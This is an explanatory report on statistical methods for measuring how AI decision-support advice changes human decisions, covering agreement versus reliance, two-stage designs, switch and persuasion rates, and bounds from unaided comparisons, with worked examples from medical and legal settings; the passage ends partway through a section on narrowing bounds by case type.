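# Measuring how AI advice changes human decisions when no first answer was recorded

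## Why agreement with AI advice does not show reliance

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, prediction or risk score but leaves the decision to them. A judge may see a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, a radiologist may see a scan with a suspicious region marked by software, and a child-welfare worker may see a number beside a new report of neglect. The reasons for keeping a person in charge are partly legal. As Berger, Analytis and colleagues note in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), society can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

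Human oversight of AI is most useful when people follow the software's correct advice and reject its errors. Researchers and regulators therefore want to know how often advice changes a decision, measured separately for correct and incorrect advice. When no one recorded a person's answer before they saw the advice, the data include only the advice and the final decision. The easiest figure to compute is how often the two match, but this is a poor measure of influence because people often reach the same answer as the software without its help.

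### Two potential decisions

A case here consists of a yes-or-no decision, a piece of advice, and a correct answer that someone can establish later. The person deciding has two potential decisions, the one they would make without the advice and the one they would make after seeing it. *Triage Score* (2026), a paper on risk assessment, applies this idea to judges and writes D(z) for the decision a judge would make under condition z, so D(0) is the unaided decision and D(1) is the aided decision.

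Agreement means that the final decision matches the advice, for whatever reason. Reliance also requires that the person would have decided otherwise without the advice, so D(1) matches the advice and D(0) does not. This is a causal claim, and testing it directly would require seeing both decisions for the same case. We usually see only one, because a judge who has read a score cannot then decide as if they had never read it, and a judge who decided without the score leaves no record of what they would have decided with it. Some experiments ask for a first answer before showing the advice (the two-stage design), but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) points out that many real decisions have no such step.

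A formula in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo, Wu and colleagues, makes the dependence on the unaided answer explicit. Their reliance level is the probability that the person ends up with the AI's recommendation, given that this recommendation differs from the person's own:

Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

When the person's own answer matches the AI's, the quantity is undefined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes such cases, because they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or already had the same opinion. Guo and colleagues assume that the researcher has the person's own answer. Without it, the researcher can't tell which cases to include in the calculation.

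### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right on 800 of them. People working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. On the 800 cases the AI gets right, they give the same correct answer 560 times. On the 200 it gets wrong, they are also wrong 60 times, and because there are only two possible answers, their wrong answer is the same as the AI's. In total, they match the AI on 620 cases without having seen its advice.

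When they see the advice, they are right on 85% of the cases where the AI is right, which gives 680 matches. They are right on 55% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and in the other 90 they match the bad advice, for a total of 770 matches.

Agreement is therefore 77%. If the advice led nobody to abandon an answer that already matched it, 62 of those points would have occurred anyway, and the advice raised agreement by 15 points. A manager who used 77% as the measure of the system's influence would overstate that increase about fivefold. The manager would also not see that 120 of the additional matches are with correct advice and 30 are with incorrect advice. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, slightly below the 80% that the AI would achieve alone.

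These figures can be calculated only by comparison with unaided people, and a typical workplace has no data on them, only four counts. The table lists these counts under the names Schoeffer and colleagues give them, with the numbers from the example and the two histories that could have produced each count.

| Outcome | Advice | Final decision | Cases | What the person would have decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
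| Correct adherence | Right | Right | 680 | The right answer, or a wrong one that the advice corrected |
| Wrong adherence | Wrong | Wrong | 90 | The wrong answer, or a right one that the advice overturned |
| Correct overriding | Wrong | Right | 110 | The right answer, or a wrong one that the person dropped on seeing the advice |
| Wrong overriding | Right | Wrong | 120 | The wrong answer, or a right one that the person dropped on seeing the advice |

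A corrected error is one that a person would make alone but avoids with the advice, and an induced error is one that a person would avoid alone but makes with the advice. Both are counted in the same cells as decisions that the advice did not affect. The last two rows may also include people who moved away from what the AI recommended. Such cases may be rare, but the four counts cannot rule them out.

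A second group of people never looks at the advice. They happen to find the same cases hard as the AI does, so working alone they are right on 85% of the cases where it is right and 55% of those where it is wrong. Their record has the same four counts as the first group's: 680 correct adherences, 90 wrong adherences, 110 correct overrides and 120 wrong overrides. Yet the advice produced at least 150 of the matches in the first group and none in the second. Because the counts are identical, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two groups, however large the sample.

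Of the four counts, correct adherence plus wrong overriding gives the AI's accuracy (68% + 12% = 80%), and correct adherence plus correct overriding gives the accuracy of the final decisions (68% + 11% = 79%). Schoeffer and colleagues built their framework to separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it, and the counts are enough for that. When the AI is right 80% of the time and people agree with it 77% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on which recommendations they accept. But Schoeffer and colleagues use "reliance" for any adhering or overriding, whatever the person would have done alone, so this report calls what they describe patterns of agreement.

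Experiments also often treat agreement as reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten took what they call the traditional view, in which any match with wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Eight reported the plain agreement rate. Such measures are probably more common in the wider literature, since the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Most of the 22 studies had the data for a better measure, because 20 used a procedure with more than one step, typically recording the person's own answer first.

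In the example, the traditional measure gives an over-reliance rate of 45%, or 90 of the 200 cases with wrong advice. The unaided people would score 30% on the same measure, even though they never saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis also describe how three schools of measurement label the same events. When the person is wrong alone, the AI is also wrong and the final answer stays wrong, the result is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in a second. It has no label in a third view, which covers only cases of initial disagreement. Two studies can therefore report very different over-reliance rates even if their participants behaved the same way.

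### Agreement that needs no advice

The 620 matches in the example follow from a short formula. If p is the person's accuracy, q is the AI's, and the errors of one are independent of the errors of the other, then on a yes-or-no question the two agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term covers cases where both are right and the second covers cases where both are wrong. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the sum is 0.62. As long as both parties are right more than half the time, raising the accuracy of either one raises the sum. If the AI is replaced with one that is right 90% of the time, unaided agreement rises from 62% to 66%. If the people are also right 90% of the time, it reaches 82%. Agreement at a hospital will therefore rise when it buys more accurate software or hires more accurate doctors, even if no doctor uses the software.

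Assuming that people and the AI err independently is convenient but often wrong, because some cases, such as a blurred scan, are hard for both. If the accuracies stay at 70% and 80% but all 200 of the AI's errors fall on cases that people also get wrong, unaided agreement is 90%. If the two never err on the same case, it is 50%. Subtracting the right amount of coincidental agreement therefore requires knowing how much the errors overlap, as well as both accuracies.

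In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi varied this overlap by building decision aids that were equally accurate but made mistakes on different cases. Some aids were wrong where most people are wrong, and others were wrong where most people are right. In the main experiment, 596 participants judged ages from photographs, predicted reoffending or predicted the outcome of speed dates, answering once before the advice and once after. Final agreement was 84% with the aids that had human-like errors and 58% with the opposite kind. From the final answers alone, the first kind would seem far more influential.

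The first answers correct that impression, because participants already matched the human-like aids in 74% of cases, and the others in 43%, before seeing any advice. Advice then raised agreement by about 10 percentage points for the human-like aids and 14 for the others, so the aids with lower final agreement had changed more decisions. Participants accepted opposing advice more often from the human-like aids (43% of the time, against 26%), but they received such advice from them less often. Which type of aid was more influential therefore depends on whether one counts changed decisions per case or per disagreement, and final agreement measures neither rate.

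These aids were artificial, with errors placed for maximum contrast. Berger and colleagues worked mostly with the output of real models. They pooled ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024, covering more than 41,000 decisions by dermatologists, endoscopists and lay participants. People and AI disagreed in about 33% of cases on average, so they agreed in about two thirds before the advice could have any effect. Where they disagreed, people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Combining these averages puts final agreement at roughly three quarters of cases, with about ten percentage points due to advice. The calculation is crude because the datasets differ a good deal, but most of the final agreement clearly existed before the advice.

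The pooled data also contain a direct sign that people and AI make some of the same errors. Berger and colleagues were testing a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles disagreements between the AI and a first person. When the AI was the one in error, the second person still agreed with it 53% of the time. These people made the same mistake as the AI independently, but in a record of only advice and final decisions, they would look as if bad advice had misled them.

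### Partial use of advice

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on clinical software, argues that decisions in much of medicine cannot be classified simply as matching the advice or not, as they have been so far. Clinicians may follow only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is, or take an idea from the output without adopting its conclusion. Even a wrong diagnosis from the software may help the patient by prompting the doctor to run a test or bring forward a follow-up visit. An experiment that records only whether the doctor accepted the diagnosis misses these effects.

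Advice can also influence a decision that ends up disagreeing with it, which is the opposite of what happened in the 1,000 cases, where agreement hid a lack of influence. Suppose a doctor would give a patient 1,000 millilitres of fluid, the software recommends 500, and the doctor settles on 700. A yes-or-no record would count this as an override, although the advice moved the dose three fifths of the way to the recommendation. Advice can also have an effect when it matches the doctor's own diagnosis, because a doctor whose diagnosis is confirmed may skip a further test they would otherwise have ordered.

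This is a strong objection to coding decisions as yes or no, but a weaker one to defining reliance by potential decisions. D(0) and D(1) can be doses, lists of tests or written reports, and researchers can still ask how they differ. Answering is harder, because researchers must reconstruct an unseen dose or report and decide what counts as movement toward the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues want experiments closer to real work, such as ones in which radiologists write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for an actual patient. They do not propose abandoning measures of reliance altogether. They argue from examples in earlier studies, including their own work with intensive-care clinicians, and do not estimate how often people use advice partially or how much this would change the results of yes-or-no experiments.

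## What asking for a first answer measures, and what it changes

The most direct way to learn what someone would decide without AI advice is to ask them before they see it. In a two-stage design, a person studies the case and records a first answer, then sees the advice and records a final answer. If the first answer is the unaided decision D(0) and the final answer is the aided decision D(1), the researcher has both potential decisions for the same person and case.

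The two-stage procedure comes from research on how people take advice from one another. Researchers in that field call the arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which an advisor gives an opinion and a "judge" makes the decision. In studies of AI, the software is the advisor. Raees and Papangelis consider the procedure standard in recent work. They reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which recruited novices, and only four of the 22 showed people the case and the advice together. First answers are probably less common in the wider literature, because the review selected studies that measured appropriate reliance, and several measures of it require a first answer.

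### Measures built on the first answer

Ten of the 22 studies reported relative AI reliance (RAIR), and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR), a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2022. Each is a share of the cases in which the person and the AI began with different answers and one of them was right:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

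RSR = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice

On a yes-or-no question, RAIR is the switch rate for correct advice, and 1 − RSR is the switch rate for wrong advice. The switch rate is the share of decisions that would differ from the advice if made unaided but match it once the person has seen it. The switch rate for wrong advice is a stricter measure of over-reliance than the traditional rate because it leaves out people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway.

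Suppose a researcher had collected first answers in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, and nobody abandoned a first answer that matched the advice. When the AI was right, people's first answers were wrong in 240 cases, and they corrected 120 of them after seeing the advice, so RAIR is 0.5. When the AI was wrong, people's first answers were right in 140 cases, and they kept 110 of them, so RSR is 0.79. The over-reliance rate is therefore 21%, compared with 45% on the traditional measure. The second group in that example, who never looked at the advice, would have a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, even though their final decisions produced the same four counts.

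*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows why researchers report the two measures together. Its 46 lay participants used two AI tools to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart, and one of the tools was trained on data in which dengue was far too common. The researchers showed 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each tool, so both seemed equally accurate. Average RAIR was 0.55 with the balanced tool and 0.12 with the biased one, while average RSR was 0.58 and 0.75, respectively. Participants resisted the biased tool's errors more often, but they also rejected most of the correct advice that could have helped them.

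For answers on a numerical scale, the usual measure is weight of advice, which Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

The doctor who moved from 1,000 millilitres of fluid to 700 after the software recommended 500 has a weight of advice of 0.6. A score of 0 means that the person did not move, and 1 means that they adopted the advice completely. Some versions of the formula use absolute differences, so a doctor who reacted against the advice and raised the dose to 1,300 would also score 0.6. Neither version accounts for whether the advice was correct, so researchers must calculate the score separately for good and bad advice.

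### When the first answer already matches the advice

None of these measures covers cases where the first answer and the advice are the same. RAIR and RSR exclude them, and calculating weight of advice would require dividing by zero. In the example, this removes 620 of the 1,000 cases. The advice may still have had an effect in those cases, but a second answer that is the same as the first gives no evidence either way.

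Campagner and colleagues try to recover some of this information by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. Their appropriate reliance score counts a match between a correct first answer and correct advice as a success if confidence rises, and a match between two wrong answers as a success if confidence falls. It also counts every case in which the person corrects an error or keeps a correct answer against wrong advice. They then compare the score, A, with the score expected by chance, E[A]:

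Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − A) ÷ (1 − E[A])

The chance calculation has two weaknesses. It treats the person's decisions and the AI's as independent, although the two often make the same mistakes. It also assumes that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall, and ignores the possibility that it stays the same. Someone who is right, sees matching advice and repeats the same rating therefore counts as a failure, although the calculation assumes a 50% probability of success by chance. This may be why three of the four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed have negative scores. In one of them, on spinal X-rays, the odds of an error were half as high in the final answers as in the first, yet appropriate influence was −0.22.

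The second new measure, the influence index, is simpler. It is the final answers' agreement with the AI, corrected for chance, minus the same figure for the first answers. All four studies used a two-stage design with simulated or experimental AI advice.

| Task | Participants | Final agreement with AI | Answers changed | Changed to match AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 7% | 0.13 |
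| Electrocardiograms | 21 | 79% | 10% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 3% | About 0 |

The last two rows have almost the same final agreement but very different influence. The X-ray figures are imprecise because they come from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each.

The influence index can be zero even when people change their answers. The radiologists in the MRI study changed 6% of their answers, and only half of those changes brought them into line with the AI. If the answers were yes or no, as the framework assumes, the other half moved them away from the AI, and the changes cancelled out. Some changes in both directions may have come from taking a second look at a difficult scan rather than from the advice. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need another group that looked twice and received no advice.

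### The cost of following the AI on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues use each person's own answer to calculate how much accuracy people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much they lose by following it on the wrong cases. In the 1,000 cases, people followed the AI in 150 of the 380 disagreements, so the reliance level is 39%.

To judge whether 39% is too high or too low, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the AI's answer and the person's own answer, and chooses between the two answers. They compare four scores, shown here as accuracies for the example.

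| Score | Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | Someone who always uses the more accurate source, here the AI | 80% |
| R | The rational decision-maker, choosing case by case | 94% |
| Rₘ | The rational decision-maker, limited to following the AI as often as the real people did | 85% |
| B | The real people | 79% |

The loss from following the AI at the wrong rate (reliance loss) is (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), or 0.64. The loss from choosing the wrong cases (discrimination loss) is (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), or 0.43. The 94% is an upper limit because reaching it requires always being able to tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and letting the rational decision-maker use only what each group has in common.

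With the upper limit as the standard, the ideal reliance level is 63%, because the AI is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements. The people in the example therefore under-rely on the AI, although their over-reliance rate is 45% by the traditional measure. Both can be true because people followed the AI less often than they should have, and some of the times they did follow it were mistakes. Guo and colleagues found a different pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal, but this caused little loss, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

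A researcher can calculate only one of the four scores, B, without the person's own answer, so Guo and colleagues assume that answer is available. They also assume that people both form their own view and consult the AI. The reliance level would be misleading if someone copied the AI without thinking or never looked at it, so Guo and colleagues recommend designing experiments to prevent both. Asking for a first answer prevents the copying, but the experiment then no longer represents workplaces where people are free to copy.

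### Whether the first answer changes the final one

A two-stage experiment can stand in for ordinary use of AI advice only if people would have given the same final answers without recording a first one. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, or may see little point in reopening a case they have finished. Recording an answer may also make them think harder, which would give them better grounds for rejecting the advice.

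In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of asking for a first answer on veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Nineteen radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image (the one-step group), and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the output (the two-step group). The researchers balanced the groups for experience and for previous work labelling images for AI training, but they do not describe the assignment as random.

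Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. Most findings were absent from most images, so both figures mostly reflect easy agreement that a finding was absent. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the one-step group accepted it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65%.

The radiologists in the two-step group revised only 70 of their 10,560 first answers. In at least 65 of those revisions, the first answer had disagreed with the AI. The radiologists therefore gave way in about 5% of disagreements, far less often than the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled datasets.

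These numbers give a rough estimate of how much influence the two-step design missed. Revisions raised the two-step group's agreement with the AI by about 0.6 percentage points, so its first answers must have matched the AI about 88.4% of the time. If the one-step group would have agreed with the AI equally often without advice, the advice raised its agreement by about 2.6 points, or about four times as much. For flagged findings, the increases are about 4 points in the two-step group and 10 in the one-step group. The ratios are very uncertain because the groups were small and the published percentages are rounded, but it is clear that revisions may not capture the full effect of showing the advice at the start.

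A second comparison helps rule out the possibility that the one-step radiologists would have agreed with the AI more often even without seeing its advice. The software displayed a flag when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold should be similar apart from the flag. In the one-step group, radiologists marked 20% of findings as present just below the threshold and 48% just above it. In the two-step group, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Real differences between the findings may explain some of the increase in each group, but those differences were the same for both groups because everyone read the same images.

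Asking for a first answer seems to have reduced the use of both good and bad advice. On the findings where the researchers trusted the correct answer most, radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately (the one-step group) were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who gave a first answer (the two-step group). When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%, a gap that chance could explain. The effect also seems to depend on the stakes. For critical findings, the one-step group accepted 67% of the AI's flags and the two-step group accepted 65%. For other findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

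The procedure may explain part of the low revision rate. To change an answer, radiologists had to go back through a list of 33 findings, and those in the two-step group often spent little time on the AI's output. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group. A single yes-or-no question would make revision easier. In the four studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, people changed between 6% and 24% of their answers.

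Earlier experiments with lay participants had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, Green and Chen found a slight improvement in accuracy, and an experiment on predicting re-arrest, published in 2021, found no difference. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the re-arrest experiment and concluded that people who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. That comparison is weakened because the participants who saw the advice immediately never gave an answer of their own, so the human prediction used in the calculation has to come from another source.

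First answers may also stop being unaided as an experiment goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants using the biased tool increasingly chose dengue even before seeing its advice on each new patient.

The two-stage design records each time a person changes their answer after seeing advice, which is hard to do any other way. A researcher can identify which doctor dropped a correct diagnosis, on which scan and after what advice, and can count corrected and induced errors separately without a statistical model. It is also the right design for studying a workplace that requires a first answer. Mars was considering both formats for actual use, and the low revision rate is the relevant result for the two-step format. Where staff see the advice as soon as they open a case, that rate would probably understate how often the advice changes their decisions.

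## What a comparison with unaided decisions can and cannot identify

Researchers can avoid the side effects of asking for a first answer by comparing two sets of decisions, one from people who saw the advice and one from people who did not. The aided group can then use the advice as it would at work. But researchers observe only one of the two potential decisions for each case, so they have totals for the two groups but no before-and-after record for any person.

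The calculations below assume favourable conditions. The two groups have similar people and cases, as they would after random assignment, and both are large enough for chance differences not to matter. The system computes its advice on the unaided cases without showing it to anyone (silent recording), and the researcher knows the correct answer to every case. The last condition does not hold in courts, because when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial.

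### Four possible responses to advice

Researchers do the calculation twice, once for cases with correct advice and once for cases with wrong advice. In each, a0 is the share of unaided decisions that match the advice and a1 is the share of aided decisions that match it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a0 is 0.70 and a1 is 0.85 when the advice is correct, and a0 is 0.30 and a1 is 0.45 when it is wrong.

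On a yes-or-no question, a person can respond to a piece of advice in four ways.

| Response type | Decision without the advice | Decision with the advice | Result if the advice is correct | Result if the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | Matches | Matches | Right either way | Wrong either way |
| Never match | Differs | Differs | Wrong either way | Right either way |
| Switch to the advice | Differs | Matches | Corrected error | Induced error |
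| Switch away from the advice | Matches | Differs | Induced error | Corrected error |

A type describes one person's response on one case. The same judge can switch to the advice for one defendant and never match it for the next, and may respond differently after a year of using the software.

Unaided matches come from the people who always match and the people who switch away. Aided matches come from the people who always match and the people who switch to the advice. So:

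a0 = always match + switch away

a1 = always match + switch to

a1 − a0 = switch to − switch away

The comparison therefore identifies the net effect of the advice, which is the number of people who switched to the advised answer minus the number who switched away from it, but it does not identify either number separately. In the 200 cases with wrong advice, the number of answers that match the advice rises from 60 without it to 90 with it. Thirty people may have switched to the wrong answer while nobody switched away, or 90 may have switched to it while 60 switched away.

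| Response to wrong advice | Fewest switches | Most switches |
|---|---|---|
| Always match | 60 | 0 |
| Never match | 110 | 50 |
| Switch to the advice | 30 | 90 |
| Switch away from the advice | 0 | 60 |
| Unaided matches | 60 | 60 |
| Aided matches | 90 | 90 |

The net effect is enough for a hospital that only wants to know whether the software improves accuracy. In the example, accuracy rises by 9 points in both columns (12 points gained from correct advice, less 3 lost to wrong advice). A hospital that wants to train its doctors to resist bad advice also needs to know how many of them gave way to it, and the two columns differ on that number by a factor of three.

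### The range of possible switch rates

The most switches that the data allow follow from two limits. The share of people who switch to the advice cannot exceed the share who match it after seeing it, a1, or the share who would differ from it alone, 1 − a0. The share also cannot be negative or smaller than the net effect. So:

max(0, a1 − a0) ≤ share who switch to the advice ≤ min(a1, 1 − a0)

The switch rate is the share of people who switch to the advice divided by 1 − a0, the share who would disagree with it when deciding alone, since only they can switch. For wrong advice, the share who switch is between 0.15 and 0.45, so the over-reliance rate is between 21% and 64%. For correct advice, the share who switch is between 0.15 and 0.30, so the switch rate is between 50% and 100%.

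Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, state them for the switch rate and note that they are sharp, meaning that every value in the range is compatible with the two totals. Random assignment does not narrow the bounds, because an experiment identifies the outcome rate under each condition but not how the two outcomes pair up within a person. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains this for medical treatment. A larger sample does not narrow the bounds either, because it only makes the estimates of a0 and a1 more precise.

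The upper limit on the switch rate is below 100% only if a0 and a1 add up to less than 1. This will often be true when competent people get wrong advice, but rarely when the advice is correct. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence*, a randomised study from 2021, physicians' diagnoses matched one on the AI's list 55.1% of the time without the list and 70.2% with it. That is a net increase of 15.1 percentage points, but the switch rate across correct and wrong lists combined could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

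The same limits apply when decisions are scored by whether they are right instead of whether they match the advice. Studies that record both decisions show where the true figure can fall within such a range. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, a 2025 study of children's X-rays, residents were right about 87.5% of patients alone and 90.1% with the AI. Based on those totals alone, residents could have corrected between 21% and 100% of their errors after seeing the AI's advice. The paired records show that they corrected 33%, or 4.1% of all diagnoses, and changed a right answer to a wrong one in another 1.5%.

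*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a 2026 study, found a quite different result. Radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Their diagnoses changed in 128 of 500 cases, improving in 104 and worsening in 24. They were right in 77% of cases alone and 93% with the model. Those totals imply that between 70% and 100% of errors were corrected, and the actual figure was 91%. Some changes in both studies may have come from looking at the case again, but the fracture result is close to the bottom of its range and the MRI result is in the upper part of its own. Researchers who have only the totals therefore cannot safely assume any particular point within the range.

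### The persuasion rate

The lower limit becomes the exact answer if advice never pushes anyone away from what it recommends. Under this one-direction assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, the flow away from the advice is zero, and:

Switch rate = (a1 − a0) ÷ (1 − a0)

In the example, this gives 21% for wrong advice and 50% for correct advice, the same figures as the two-stage version.

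Economists call this quantity the persuasion rate and use it to compare advertisements, news channels and political campaigns. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, credit the measure to DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*. In one of their examples, an experiment Gosnell published in 1926, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%. The card could only persuade the 67% who would not have registered without it, so the persuasion rate is 9 ÷ 67, or 13.4%. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, defined the rate in terms of potential decisions and proved that the formula is correct under monotonicity when everyone in the treated group receives the message.

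Often only some people in the treated group are exposed to the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore also divide the effect by the difference in exposure between the groups. Exposure can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The arrival of Fox News on local cable raised the Republican vote share by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, but DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on the audience measure. In an earlier working paper, they put the range at 3% to 8%.

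The same difficulty arises if a hospital gives doctors access to AI advice but does not know who reads it. Jun and Lee show that dividing by the exposure rate does not generally give the persuasion rate of any actual group, because people who choose to read a message may be easier or harder to persuade than those who do not. They derive limits instead. Suppose that only half of the aided people in the example opened the advice. Even under the one-direction assumption, the over-reliance rate if everyone read it would be between 21% and 93%. The lower limit does not depend on exposure, but the upper limit rises to 100% if the hospital knows nothing about who opened the advice.

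The one-direction assumption also has some use in a workplace with no unaided decisions. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, use assumptions of this kind to bound the effect of televised election debates without an experiment. In the simplest version for AI advice, a0 can be anything from zero to a1, so the switch rate also lies between zero and a1. For wrong advice in the example, this gives 0% to 45%. The upper end is the traditional over-reliance rate, so that rate is a ceiling on the true switch rate if the assumption holds.

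The four response types are principal strata, groups defined by what would happen to each member under every condition. *Informed decision-making* traces the idea to the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin, who used it to compare treatments within groups of patients with the same potential outcomes. A 2026 paper on trials with older people, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, explains which members of such groups a researcher can identify under monotonicity. Under the same assumption, anyone who matches the AI advice without seeing it must be an "always match", and anyone who differs after seeing it must be a "never match". The other two observed groups each contain a mix of response types. Of the 90 people who match wrong advice after seeing it, 60 would have made the same mistake alone and 30 were misled, but the data don't show which people were misled.

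This is the basis of a common objection to principal strata. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that the strata are unknown subsets of the population, so an effect within one may be of little use to decision-makers, and that estimating such effects can require assumptions no experiment could prove false. A hospital cannot, for example, send the 30 misled doctors on a course, because it does not know who they are. The objection is weaker when the strata are used to count induced errors, because the hospital can compare that number between two versions of the software without knowing who made the errors.

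### When advice pushes people away

Jun and Lee suggest that a message might backfire because of distrust, annoyance or a feeling of coercion. None of these necessarily violates the one-direction assumption. A person who distrusts the software and ignores it makes the same decision as they would have without it, which lowers the switch rate but doesn't move anyone away from the advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants rejected AI recommendations in favour of their own worse judgments because of how relying on the AI might make them look. They could revise an answer only if the AI disagreed with it, so the experiment shows refusal to switch to the AI's answer but could not have detected switching away from it.

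The assumption fails when someone would have given the advised answer alone but gives a different one after seeing the advice. A judge who thinks a risk score is systematically too lenient might treat a low score as a reason for caution and detain a defendant they would otherwise have released. Advice can also have this effect by prompting a closer look. A radiologist who would have called a shadow suspicious at first glance might examine it closely because the software flagged it, and realise that it is harmless. The flag was wrong, but it led the radiologist to avoid an error, so a failure of the assumption can be good for the patient.

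Two-stage experiments give the most direct evidence, and most of it suggests that such cases are uncommon. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, asked dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI classifier's output. The dermatologists changed their answer about 1% of the time when they and the classifier had both been wrong, compared with 46% when only they had been wrong. In a pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed an answer that the advice confirmed, and the main experiment then left out cases where the advice confirmed the answer. The knee MRI readers in Campagner and colleagues' data are an exception, since they made few changes and only half of those moved towards the AI.

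Two-stage experiments provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because recording a first answer may discourage people from reconsidering it, especially when the software agrees with it. People who see the advice first may look for faults in it from the start, and these experiments cannot show how often they do.

Evidence on the proposed causes of backlash is limited. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether experts who repeatedly disagree with an AI become annoyed and accept less of its later advice. Among experts who always received advice, acceptance fell more for those who had met fewer disagreements, the opposite of what annoyance would cause. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, 81% of participants changed their portfolios after seeing a recommendation. Those who wrongly believed their own portfolio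 was better changed it as much as the others, but less of the change went towards the AI's proposal. The experiment measured these beliefs only afterwards, so they may have resulted from the choice. Still, the finding suggests that advice can prompt people to reconsider a decision without determining what they choose.

A more basic problem is that the same person can decide the same case differently on different occasions. Suppose a manager hires 60% of similar sales applicants when working alone and 80% when the software recommends hiring. If the manager's mood on the day would have been the same under both conditions, the advice changes 20% of decisions from rejecting to hiring and none from hiring to rejecting. If the decisions with and without advice are statistically independent, 32% change to hiring and 12% change to rejecting. Hiring rises by 20 percentage points in both cases, and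 no experiment can distinguish them, because nobody can make the same decision twice in the same state of mind.

We can avoid choosing between these accounts by assuming only that people who would choose the advised answer on their own are at least as likely to choose it after seeing the advice as people who would not. This allows some switching away from the advised answer, including switching caused by fresh draws. Under this assumption, the switch rate cannot exceed a1, so the over-reliance rate in the example lies between 21% and 45%, and the switch rate for correct advice lies between 50% and 85%. The assumption could still fail if many people use the advice in a contrarian way, but it is much weaker than assuming perfect consistency.

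### How information about cases and people narrows the range

Researchers can also narrow the range without assuming anything about behaviour, by calculating the limits separately for different kinds of case and then combining them. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that this gives the narrowest range the data allow. Suppose the 200 cases with wrong advice consist of 100 clear scans and 100 blurred ones.

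| Cases with wrong advice | Unaided matches | Aided matches | Possible switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear scans | 5 | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| 100 blurred scans | 55 | 80 | 25 to 45 |
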